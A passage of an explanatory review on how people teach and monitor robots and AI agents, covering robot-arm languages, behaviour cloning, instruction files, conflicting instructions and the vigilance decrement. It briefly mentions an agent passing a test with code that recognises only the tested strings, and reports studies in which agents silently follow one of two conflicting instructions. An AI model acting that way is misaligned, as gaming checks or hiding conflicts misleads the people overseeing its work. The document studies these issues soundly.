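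One chain in the report closes a valve. The arm follows a stored path to the valve, and the computer returns control to the operator, who lines up the hand. When the operator presses "continue", the arm moves forward, grips the valve, runs another chain twice to turn it, lets go, backs off and retraces its path. With SUPERMAN, the operator positions the hand before the program starts, while a Perceptronics operator can schedule that step in the middle of a chain.

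The two languages differ most in how they handle conditions. Chu and colleagues deliberately left out loops and "if" statements to keep the language simple. Some commands have tests built in, such as "grasp", which closes the hand until it meets a certain force. But a chain can only turn a valve a fixed number of times, such as twice, and not until it is tight. The operator has to watch each run and decide whether to repeat the chain, whereas SUPERMAN's programmer would specify the condition once, while teaching.

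They also rejected free English. Chu and colleagues cite a 1973 study by William Ferrell which found that people controlled an arm better with an artificial, restricted language. People can easily state a task's goal in ordinary English but struggle to describe the positions and timing of the movements. Brooks and Sheridan made a similar argument using the example of a surgeon, who says "scalpel" because a full sentence would be slower and no clearer.

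The experiments used 6 to 12 paid subjects, who did simulated maintenance on a set of pipes. In the first year, subjects worked faster when they steered the hand directly while the computer worked out the joint movements. Letting the arm travel automatically to stored points made no significant difference, partly because defining the points took time. In the second year, commands that subjects had defined themselves produced no significant gain overall, although there were signs of a benefit when subjects reused them in a second trial.

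In the third year, a test of chains gave a clearer result. Chains cut the time to carry out the task by 51% with a normal television picture and by 60% with a poor one. The poor picture slowed subjects by 17% when they used only the basic commands, but hardly slowed them when they used chains. The saving fell to 18% when the researchers included the time subjects spent defining the chains.

These percentages give a rough idea of how the time saved by teaching grows with repetition. If a task takes 100 minutes with basic commands, the arm needs about 49 minutes with chains, and defining them takes about 33, for a total saving of 18%. A second run needs no new definitions, so two runs take about 131 minutes instead of 200, and ten take about 523 instead of 1,000. The average saving per run approaches 51%, with most of the increase in the first few runs. This assumes that the chains still fit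 the next job. If the valve has moved, the operator has to define the path again.

Both systems rely on what Brooks and Sheridan call an explicit language, in which the person spells out how to do the task. In an implicit language, the person would say "open the valve" and the machine would work out the steps. Brooks and Sheridan expected a gradual move from explicit to implicit languages as computers became able to plan as quickly as operators. Robots that accept spoken or written instructions have since moved toward implicit languages.

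### Teaching when the robot is far away

An operator can also demonstrate a task in a simulation. A German robot that flew on the Space Shuttle in 1993 had a signal delay of six to seven seconds, which made it impractical to guide the arm directly. *Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, describes how operators on the ground taught it. As with Sheridan's planning simulator, they rehearsed the task on a simulated robot and sent up the version that worked. Along with positions, they sent the sensor signals that the robot should expect, so that it could correct its own movements against the real object. This partly solves the problem of the missing part in the clamp, provided that the sensors pick up enough about the real surroundings.

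### Teaching by example

In every method described so far, a person decides which features of a demonstration matter. The worker with the pendant chooses which points to record, and SUPERMAN's operator declares points relative. Another approach is to record many complete demonstrations and train a model to copy them. Brooks and Sheridan described such a system in 1979. It would observe the operator until it had learned the task with enough confidence, then gradually take over.

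In the modern version, called behaviour cloning, an operator performs the task many times by guiding the robot, often with a replica arm like the one in the SUPERMAN experiment. Several times a second, a computer records the robot's camera images and joint readings, along with the operator's command at that moment. Training adjusts a model until it can predict the command from the images and readings, and the robot then acts on the model's predictions. Nobody has to choose a force threshold or write an "if" statement, because the model learns such distinctions from the examples, if the examples contain them.

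A machine taught by demonstration may not learn to recover from mistakes, because a skilled demonstrator rarely makes them. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University met this problem in the late 1980s, when he trained a small neural network to steer a van by copying a human driver. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained almost no examples of how to return there when the network let the van drift. Pomerleau therefore altered the camera pictures so that the van appeared to be off course, and paired them with the steering that would bring it back.

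The arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the model makes a mistake with probability *e* at each step while the robot is in situations like those the teacher demonstrated. After a mistake the robot may be somewhere the teacher never went. In the worst case, the model then gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake at the first step spoils *T* steps, a mistake at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of spoiled steps is at most

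*e* × [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = *e* × *T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of *T*. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that the extra cost of copying a teacher in this way can be on the order of *e* × *T*².

With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, *e* × *T*² is 10 steps, and the sum above comes to about 5. If the model could recover immediately from every mistake, each mistake would spoil only one step, and the expected loss would be *e* × *T* = 0.1 steps. Doubling the task length raises *e* × *T*² from 10 to 40 steps, but *e* × *T* only from 0.1 to 0.2. A model that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore do very well on short tasks but poorly on long ones.

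To get close to the lower figure, the teacher has to cover the situations that the model's own mistakes lead to. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published DAgger, a method for doing this, in 2011. Researchers train a first model on ordinary demonstrations and let it control the robot. The teacher then gives the correct command for each situation the robot reached, and the researchers add these examples to the data, retrain the model and repeat the cycle. The model then has examples of the situations its small errors lead to.

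This advantage depends on two conditions. The model must reach the same low error rate over a wider range of situations, which takes more data, and its mistakes must be reversible. If each mistake takes five steps to correct, the loss in the example is 0.5 steps instead of 0.1, which is still small. But if the robot drops a glass and breaks it, it cannot correct the mistake.

Researchers are still studying how fast errors grow. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra showed in 2024 that copying need not get worse as the task gets longer, under conditions that include a model capable of reproducing the teacher's behaviour and a limit on the total penalty for a bad run. Max Simchowitz, Daniel Pfrommer and Ali Jadbabaie showed in 2025 that with continuous movements, such as a robot's, errors can grow even faster than the square of *T* unless the model or the demonstrations are more complex.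 The square of *T* is a useful warning about long tasks, but not a reliable forecast for a particular robot.

### Robot demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

A model can make fewer decisions per task if it predicts several movements at once. In 2023 Tony Zhao and colleagues introduced ALOHA, a pair of inexpensive robot arms that an operator teaches by moving a matching pair by hand, with a model that works this way. If the model predicts ten steps at once, a task of 100 steps needs only 10 decisions, and *e* × *T*² falls from 10 steps to 0.1 decisions, or one step's worth of movement. This assumes that the error rate per decision stays the same, which is optimistic because longer predictions are harder. The robot also reacts less to what happens during each run of movements. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded 80% to 90% of the time at jobs such as slotting in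 a battery.

By 2025 developers were training a general model on demonstrations of many tasks, often from several types of robot, and then adding a smaller number for a new task. Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model could learn some new short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations. A teach pendant program needs only one careful demonstration, but the extra demonstrations let the model cope with an object that is not quite where it was last time. For a part that a clamp holds in the same place all day, teaching with the pendant still takes less work.

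People now also teach robots by correcting them. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a model, π*0.6, that it first trained on demonstrations. The company then let the model run the robot while people stepped in to correct it, and trained it further on those corrections and the robot's own successes and failures. On some tasks this more than doubled the number of successful runs per hour. Going into 2026, the human teacher's job was therefore to demonstrate the task at the start and then show the robot how to recover when it went wrong.

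Demonstrations are weakest at conveying limits. A hundred recordings of someone wiping a table may never show the cloth touching a laptop, but they don't show whether touching one is forbidden or there was never a laptop in the way. SUPERMAN's operator could at least write a test into the program. A supervisor who has taught only by example has to demonstrate steering around a laptop or state the rule in words.

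## Teaching an AI agent in ordinary language

A supervisor teaches an AI agent in ordinary language. Chu and colleagues rejected this method for their robot arm in 1980 because people struggle to describe movements in words. The problem is smaller for an agent that works on files, messages and web pages, since people already talk about that kind of work.

A language model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, recounts how models came to follow instructions. Jason Wei and colleagues trained a model on more than 60 sets of tasks, each described by an instruction in ordinary language. It beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 kinds of task it had not seen in training. Long Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on demonstrations that people had written and on people's ratings of the models' answers. People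 preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original with 175 billion. A supervisor who instructs an agent in ordinary language today relies on that kind of training.

### Sentences that a machine cannot reject

If a programmer misspells a command or leaves out a required number, the computer reports an error and usually does nothing. An English instruction almost never triggers an error like this, even when it leaves out details the agent needs. "Delete the old test orders" doesn't specify how old, or whether test orders are the ones staff placed or the ones paid for with a dummy card. The experiments on incomplete plans showed that an agent will usually pick one interpretation and carry on. If it picks the wrong one, the mistake shows up only after the work is done.

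A formal language also gives only limited protection against mistakes. SUPERMAN could not detect that a force threshold of 100 was wrong for a particular nut, but its command required a number, so the worker had to choose one. A supervisor writing in English can leave the number out without noticing.

Supervisors also find it hard to tell which details an agent needs. One developer Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed kept telling agents to write in Python even when that seemed obvious. Another described asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent wrote code that always stopped at T, but the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop. A third compared writing a prompt to writing a story, and found it hard to put the pieces in a coherent order in the 15 seconds or so that people spend on a prompt.

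### The means of teaching

A supervisor can teach an agent in several ways, and they differ in how long they last.

| Means | What it conveys | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Task prompt | the goal and limits of one job | one task |
| Worked example | a pattern to copy | one task, or longer if the supervisor saves it in a file |
| Instruction file | conventions and prohibitions for a project | every task, until someone edits it |
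| Skill | the procedure for a recurring kind of job | until someone edits it, but the agent opens it only when a job calls for it |
| Tool description | what a tool does and how to call it | as long as the tool stays connected |
| Test | what counts as a correct result | one task, or longer if it stays in the project |

The task prompt is the message that starts the job. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects and then analysed 102 Reddit threads. One developer in the threads wrote a "change contract" before each prompt, listing the files the agent could change, the expected behaviour and what it must not touch. Others supplied an outline of the program for the agent to fill in.

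A worked example shows the agent a finished case. The shop owner could paste in an order confirmation they like and ask for a refund notice in the same style, which is easier than describing the style. As with a demonstration to a robot, the agent has to infer which features of the example matter, so it may copy the customer's name along with the tone.

A skill is a folder of written instructions for one kind of job, such as preparing the monthly sales report. The agent normally sees only a short description of each skill and opens the full text when the description fits the task. A supervisor can therefore keep many skills without adding their full text to every task. By contrast, the agent reads the whole general instruction file each time.

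Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because the supervisor rarely writes them. A person who connects an agent to a calendar also gives the agent the instructions written by the calendar tool's maker. Kutomanov reports that on AgentIF, a test built from the instructions of real agent applications, models did worst on tool descriptions and on instructions with complex structures such as "if this, then that". The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instruction sets.

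Tests restore some of the strictness of a formal language. If the owner writes a test that requires the checkout page to accept "BT1 5GS" and reject "12345", the agent can run it and get a clear pass or fail. However, a test covers only the cases someone thought of, and an agent can pass this one with code that recognises just those two strings.

### How many instructions an agent can follow at once

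Every sentence in an instruction file competes for the model's attention with the others and with the task prompt. In 2025 Jaroslawicz and colleagues measured this effect with IFScale, a test in which a model must include up to 500 given words in a business report. *Curating Always-Loaded Context for LLM Agents* (2026) re-scored the results for 24 model configurations. Every configuration included at least 92% of the words when given ten, but between 7% and 69% when given 500.

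The supervisor usually needs the agent to follow every instruction, which is much harder than following any one of them. If an agent follows each instruction 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all of them in 60% of runs when there are ten (0.95¹⁰) and in 36% when there are twenty. If it follows each instruction 99% of the time, it follows all twenty in 82% of runs.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on sets of 1 to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and used a program to check each one. On average, models met a single constraint about 71% of the time. With eight constraints, they met each one 41% of the time, but all eight only 5.7% of the time. Failures were nearly independent, so the multiplication above is a fair guide for one model if it uses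 the right reliability for each rule, which falls as rules are added. Asking the model to plan its answer first made no difference, and letting it correct itself or take the best of five attempts gained only one or two constraints.

The number of constraints models can meet at once has been rising quickly. GPT-5.2's chance of meeting all of them fell below 50% at two constraints, GPT-5.4 Pro's at three and GPT-5.5's at seven. Among Anthropic's models, that threshold rose from two for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to six for Claude 4.7 Opus. Newer models probably do better.

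The limit also depends on the kind of rule. A rule against using the letter "e" affects every word of an answer, while a rule about where to save a file applies once. Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, on rules that each replaced one word with another. It could follow about 37 of these rules at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly.

Kutomanov's survey of earlier experiments reports that when models had to solve a demanding problem while following instructions, they became worse at meeting requirements about the end of an answer, but hardly worse at obeying prohibitions. This is encouraging for supervisors who set limits such as "never delete anything in this folder". The survey also reports that compliance falls over long conversations. In one 50-turn test, it fell by more than 11% for a single rule and by more than 38% for several rules. In two other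 experiments, repeating the instructions at the end of the input recovered much of the loss.

### When instructions conflict

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that some of the decline comes from conflicts between instructions, in sets of up to ten instructions. Vasileva's procedure for building tests suggests how common outright contradictions can be. It drew constraints at random and discarded sets that nobody could satisfy, which removed about a third of the sets of four constraints and about 98% of the sets of twelve. People don't write instruction files at random, but a file to which five colleagues have added rules over a year may well contain a contradiction.

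A contradiction in a formal program sometimes stops it from running, but an agent given contradictory instructions usually favours one side. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles in the same prompt, such as advising as a buyer and as a seller, with neither taking priority. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time. While doing a task, they pointed it out in 22% of answers and hinted at some tension in another 36%. In 45% of answers they followed only one role. The apparent compromises were often lopsided too, and in the buyer and seller case 62% favoured the buyer.

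An agent can also receive conflicting instructions from different sources. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, built tasks in which the company's policy, the project's configuration, the user, a tool's output and a saved note could each contain a different instruction, such as five ways of capitalising the same field name. They collected 1.89 million replies from 14 models whose weights anyone can download, running some both with and without extended reasoning.

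When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the first won 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, the later one won in 16 of the 26 configurations. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of the replies that settled a two-way conflict mentioned the conflict. The search could have missed unusual wordings, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

Developers try to prevent such accidents by training models to rank their sources, so that the system message (standing instructions from whoever set up the agent) outranks the user, and the user outranks tool output. Laddha and colleagues found that this ranking was unreliable. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every version of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, usually followed the later lines. OpenAI's gpt-oss usually followed the policy when it acted at all. The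 ranking is harder to follow when it has more levels. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test with many levels of authority on which GPT-5.4 scored 39.5%, compared with above 99% on tests with two.

Suppose the shop's instruction file forbids changes to the pricing code, and the owner asks the agent to fix a discount that the pricing code calculates. Which instruction the agent follows may depend on the model and on the order in which the agent reads them, and the owner may never learn that they conflicted. Adding "you may edit the pricing code for this task" to the prompt removes the conflict.

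### Whether instruction files help coding agents

More than 60,000 public software projects have an instruction file for AI agents. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four agents on 138 real tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. The agents worked with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file, and the researchers used tests to check whether each solution worked.

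The success rate was 2.4% higher on average with the developers' files and 2% lower with the generated files, but both differences could be due to chance. The agents took more steps with either kind of file, and the cost rose by about 20% with generated files and by up to 19% with developers' files.

The files did affect how the agents worked. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python software, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. With the files, agents also ran more tests and read more of the project. Most files included an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents find the relevant code any sooner, presumably because an agent can search the project itself.

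Khatri (2026) got a similar result in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, based on 288 runs on three projects. Claude Code solved 53% of its tasks without an instruction file and 56% with one, while OpenAI's Codex solved 59% without and 57% with. Putting the guidance in separate files for the agent to open when needed, much like skills, did not help either. In the narrowly failed runs that Khatri examined, the agents had made engineering mistakes that no fact about the project would have prevented. However, the study was small, and Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting an improvement of 30 percentage points.

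One project's file warned that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished in about a quarter less time. This result comes from only a handful of tasks, but one would expect this kind of benefit from telling an agent something that is slow to find out.

Both studies counted a run as successful if the code passed its tests, which leaves out much of what supervisors use these files for. For example, an agent's edit can pass every test and still be lost that night because another program overwrites the file. Gloaguen and colleagues also rewrote each task description to be detailed and precise, which left less for the instruction file to add than a hurried prompt would. They advise including only requirements missing from the project's other documents, which also limits the number of rules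 the agent has to follow at once.

### Robots that take instructions in words

Robot control has also moved toward ordinary language. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described a pair of models, one that reasons about the task and gives an instruction in ordinary language for each step, and another that turns those instructions into movements. In the version that Google DeepMind (2026) announced the following July, the same kind of reasoning model takes the user's instructions.

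Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) announced a model trained on demonstrations and descriptions of what each one showed. The accompanying paper, *π0.7* by Ai, Amin and colleagues, reports tests in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from the training data. In each of 14 scenarios the robot received a sequence of three to six instructions, and the new model carried out a much larger share of them than the company's two previous models. All three could follow plain instructions such as "pick up the spoon", but the new one was considerably better at unusual ones, such as picking up the object the speaker would use to eat soup.

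The researchers also tested whether the robot followed the words of an instruction or only repeated what it had seen. In the training data, rubbish always went in the bin and dishes in a tub. When they asked for the reverse, the new model did much better than its predecessors.

The wording of an instruction can greatly affect how well a robot does a task. Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations of loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that request, its robot made a few false starts and did part of the job, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Shi, one of the researchers, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* that an early version of the experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that the rate rose to 95% after about half an hour spent improving the explanation. Shi attributes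 the early failures to the team's prompts.

Other robots cope less well with new wording. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a small trial of six tasks that all began with the same arrangement of objects, so the robot could identify the task only from the instruction. An existing model made the same movement whatever the instruction and never succeeded. The improved version succeeded 50% of the time with the original wording and 40% with a paraphrase it had not seen.

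Published success rates may also overstate how well these systems perform. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, notes that researchers mostly test robots on small sets of instructions they picked themselves, and that current models can't reliably detect ambiguous or contradictory commands. A robot that misunderstands which shelf its owner meant may break something before the owner notices.

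### Where teaching begins and ends

A developer who writes a plan and gives it to an agent unchanged is planning and teaching at once. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues said that "the planning itself was the teaching", and the study counts this initial teaching as part of planning, using "teach" only for later corrective prompts. But a plan can be complete for its writer without teaching the agent. A shop owner may understand the note "fix the postcode thing, see Anna's email" perfectly well, but it teaches the agent nothing if the agent can't open the email. When a plan works unchanged, it is because its writer, knowingly or not, wrote it for the agent.

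A supervisor who approves a plan the agent wrote is planning, because the supervisor is deciding what the agent should do. The agent already has the plan in a form it can carry out, so it learns only that it may go ahead. If the supervisor adds "use the existing address table", the supervisor is also teaching. Approving a plan unchanged means accepting any guesses it contains, so the supervisor should look for them when reading it.

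Whether training counts as teaching depends on who does it and for what purpose. The people who wrote demonstrations for Ouyang and colleagues were teaching a model to follow instructions in general, on behalf of its developer. A shop owner who later uses such a model is not teaching when the developer trains a new version. But a person who records a hundred demonstrations of a job for a robot to learn is teaching through training, because they are putting their own plan into a form the machine can carry out.

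The air fryer experiment falls in between. When a person talked the robot through the steps, the instructions applied only to that run. After several sessions, Physical Intelligence trained a model on the recorded instructions so that it could produce the steps itself, and the robot then did the task without a coach.

### Does ordinary language make teaching trivial?

Ordinary language may seem to reduce teaching to almost nothing. The argument goes as follows:

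1. Teaching a machine was hard because the supervisor had to translate the plan into the machine's language.
2. AI agents understand the supervisor's language.
3. The supervisor already has the plan in that language.
4. Teaching therefore consists of handing the plan over, which takes no effort or skill.

Translation was only part of the difficulty, because a worker who could have typed the nut program in English would still have had to supply the force threshold.

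Agents mostly understand ordinary language, and recent models are much better at following several instructions at once than those of a year earlier. But an agent that understands each instruction may still fail to follow them all together, or to mention that two of them conflict.

The weakest assumption behind teaching an AI agent in ordinary language is that the supervisor has already put the plan into words. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, point out that managers can give staff brief instructions because staff learn the purposes behind them through training, conversation and working in the organisation. A manager can also ask whether an employee sees why something matters, and correct a misunderstanding. Baum and colleagues argue that supervisors can't rely on any of this with an AI agent, so they have to state those purposes explicitly.

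Baum and colleagues give the example of the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. An experienced secretary would know not to mention unpublished results to a journalist, and that a clumsy refusal to a collaborator could harm the group's reputation, but the head of the group may never have put either point into words. Baum and colleagues propose that she write down rules, limits, values and the situations in which the agent must consult her, and revise them after looking at what the agent did.

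This is a philosophical argument, and Baum and colleagues did not test it on agents. A defender of the trivial view could reply that an agent can read ten years of the group's email and work out its habits faster than any new secretary. The studies of instruction files give this some support, since agents found their way around a project just as quickly without an overview. But old emails are a kind of demonstration, and like the recordings of table wiping, they convey limits poorly. If nobody in the emails tells a journalist about unpublished work, the agent still can't know that the head of the group forbids it.

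## Monitoring: detecting failure in an automatic process

A machine can go wrong even when its supervisor has planned and taught well. It may carry out an instruction in a way nobody intended, a part may wear out, or conditions may change in a way the plan did not cover. The supervisor therefore has to watch it work. Most research on such monitoring comes from radar rooms, cockpits and control rooms, where a process can run for days without a fault.

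### What a look involves

Suppose an automatic controller keeps a large tank of water at 60 °C, and an operator looks after the tank along with other equipment. The operator must go through several mental steps to catch a fault.

Supervisors have to choose what to look at and when, because a control panel may have dozens of gauges. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 chapter from the US National Research Council, reports that people who don't know where a signal will appear favour the places where signals are most likely and detect fewer signals overall. A fault in an unlikely place can therefore go unnoticed for a long time.

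Operators then have to estimate the state of the process. A reading of 60 °C may mean that the water is at 60 °C or that the thermometer is stuck there. To tell which, they need another reading, such as the power going to the heater.

The operator compares this estimate with what they expected. If the heater normally runs at half power and is now at 90%, something is taking heat out of the tank, perhaps a leak or torn insulation. The temperature can stay normal while the fault grows, because a good controller makes up the lost heat until the heater reaches full power. An operator who doesn't know the heater's usual power can't tell that 90% is unusual.

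Finally, the operator has to decide whether the difference indicates a fault. A heater also works harder on a cold day, and an operator who investigates every small change will have little time for other work.

Sheridan and Hennessy organize the comparison using a scheme from Jens Rasmussen and Morten Lind, who describe a system by its purpose, its functions and its equipment. The tank's purpose is to supply hot water, one of its functions is to replace lost heat, and its equipment includes the heater and the thermometer. A system can appear to serve its purpose while one of its functions shows signs of failing. Sheridan and Hennessy add that the levels of a large system are only loosely connected, which is efficient in normal operation but makes the state of the whole system hard to judge when something fails.

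Researchers call the result of all these steps situation awareness. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes it as perceiving what is there, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. The tank operator sees that the heater is at 90% power, understands that the tank is losing heat, and predicts that the water will start to cool when the heater reaches its maximum.

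### Looking and adjusting

Changing a set point counts as monitoring under the 1984 definition, but as a small intervention under the working one.

Monitoring is worth separating from intervening because observing a process leaves it unchanged, while adjusting it can hide a fault. An operator who raises the target temperature by two degrees whenever the water seems cool may be hiding a leak, just as the controller does. The distinction blurs when an operator intervenes in order to monitor. For example, raising the target by one degree and seeing whether the heater responds tests the controller better than watching a steady gauge.

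### How often to look

A supervisor with other work can't watch all the time. Suppose they check the process every *T* minutes, and each check takes *k* minutes of working time, including the time to return to the other job. Faults arise at an average rate of *f* per minute, and an unnoticed fault causes a loss of *c* for every minute it lasts.

Looking costs *k*/*T* per minute. A fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two looks, so on average it lasts *T*/2 minutes before the next one. Altogether,

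cost per minute = *k*/*T* + *f* × *c* × *T*/2.

Frequent looks make the first term large, and infrequent looks make the second term large. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*k*/(*f* × *c*)).

With *k* = 1, *f* = 0.01 (a fault every 100 minutes on average) and *c* = 2, the best interval is 10 minutes. Looking then takes six minutes of each hour, and unnoticed faults account for another six. The interval need not be exact, since looking every 5 or every 20 minutes raises the hourly total only from 12 minutes to 15. Looking once an hour raises it to 37.

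This assumes that every look catches whatever is wrong. If a look catches a fault only with probability *q*, the fault may have to wait for a second look or a third, and its average duration becomes *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2). The best interval becomes

*T* = √(*k*/(*f* × *c* × (1/*q* − 1/2))).

If each look catches half the faults, the best interval falls to about 5.8 minutes and the time lost rises to about 21 minutes per hour. A supervisor who kept looking every 10 minutes would lose 24. Looking more often therefore recovers little of the lost time, and it would be better to make each look more likely to catch a fault. The formula also assumes that each look has an independent chance of catching the fault, but an operator who doesn't know the heater's normal power will keep missing the leak however often they look.

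The rule also depends on faults arriving at random and rarely overlapping, on the supervisor being able to stop the damage as soon as they notice it, and on damage growing steadily with time. Damage doesn't grow steadily if, for example, a tank overflows four minutes after a valve sticks. The supervisor then has to look at least every four minutes to prevent any overflow, even if looking that often isn't worthwhile on average. The time a look takes also varies, from a second for a gauge to many minutes for an AI agent's trace.

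*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a more general procedure for finding the waiting time between samples that gives the highest payoff. It assumes that the supervisor resets the controls at every sample using the best information available. The procedure uses preposterior analysis, which means calculating, before taking a sample, how much better one's decisions would be on average after seeing it. The simple rule covers a process that is either working or broken, where a look is useful only if it finds a fault. Sheridan's procedure also suits a process that drifts, where every sample can improve the setting a little. It fits the 1984 definition of monitoring because the supervisor looks and adjusts in one step.

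Sheridan and Rouse compared people with the best strategy in a task where they chose how far ahead to predict a randomly fluctuating signal. The subjects tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best. Sheridan and Rouse then worked out which costs and other conditions would have made each subject's choices sensible, and measured the error by how far these differed from the real conditions. For example, a person who looks too often may be acting as if each look cost less than it does.

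Under the simple rule, if faults become a hundred times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. In the example, it grows from 10 minutes to 100, and the share of checks that find a fault falls from one in ten to one in a hundred. The supervisor of a very reliable machine has to keep checking attentively although almost every check finds nothing.

### Watchfulness over time

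During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They were trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in regular steps, and observers had to report its occasional double steps. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives a rate of about 12 double steps per half-hour, or roughly one step in 150, over a two-hour watch. The share of double steps that observers detected fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that.

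Many later experiments found the same pattern, known as the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. Watching is also tiring. In one study, people's ratings of their fatigue rose by 120% during a 40-minute watch. In another, a dull watching task raised stress hormones, as did a hectic task with buttons, levers and pedals.

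*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes a long dispute over what declines. Observers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or more reluctant to report one. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate these explanations, counting false alarms as well as missed signals.

Suppose readings average 0 when a process is healthy and 2 when it is faulty, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The observer reports a fault whenever a reading is above 1. Three changes could each reduce the observer's success by the same amount.

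| Observer's condition | Faults reported | False alarms, as a share of healthy readings |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% |
| More cautious: reports only readings above 2 | 50% | 2% |
| Less sensitive: faulty readings now seem to scatter around 1 | 50% | 16% |
| Inattentive 40% of the time | 50% | 10% |

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found in the 1960s that observers became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that they became less sensitive. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent experiment that found both changes, along with lapses of attention. Later studies using the same method confirmed only the increased caution and the lapses.

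Growing caution may be a reasonable response to rare faults. In the example above, an observer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report readings above 1 if half of all readings are faulty. If one reading in ten is faulty, the best threshold is 2.1, and the observer catches 46% of the faults. If one in a hundred is faulty, the threshold is 3.3, and even a fully awake observer catches only about 10%, because almost every odd reading is harmless.

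The remedy is to treat a missed fault as worse than a false alarm. If a miss is a hundred times worse, the best threshold for faults that occur one time in a hundred returns to about 1. The observer again catches 84% of the faults, but about 95% of their reports are false.

### Does watchfulness decline outside the laboratory?

Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of experiments, in which people must watch something dull that they did not choose. Hemmerich and colleagues regard it as common in everyday life, as when a tired driver misses an exit.

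Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of whether vigilance declines over time in real work. An early report on radar operators found a decline after 30 to 45 minutes, but a study of 16 air traffic radar operators found none. Airport baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour did as well as those who worked for 20 minutes. Radiologists in Norway found slightly fewer cancers as a session went on, and also raised fewer false alarms.

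Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then studied breast X-rays from about 1.07 million women in England, read by 360 experts. Screening found cancer in about one woman in 120, so the signals were nearly as rare as Mackworth's double steps. The experts caught as many cancers late in a session as early, though most of them read for more than two hours. Their rate of calling women back for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the 200th case. In sessions where two experts read the same cases in opposite orders, both called back fewer women as they went on, so the drop was not simply due to easier cases coming later.

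The X-ray results are strong evidence that not every kind of watching gets worse after half an hour. But the experts set their own pace, took breaks when they chose, and had to make a decision about every woman. Each X-ray also stayed on the screen until the reader had finished with it, whereas a blip disappears. Reading X-rays is therefore closer to review than to monitoring, and the results apply less to an operator who watches a steady display, waiting for something to happen.

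### Relying on automation that seldom fails

Supervisors usually have other tasks, and often a machine that checks the process for them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people catch what such a machine misses. Forty subjects flew a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some subjects, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

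After about 20 minutes, the subjects whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was their only task, subjects caught these malfunctions very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. They could evidently recognize the malfunctions, so the steering and fuel tasks had probably taken their attention.

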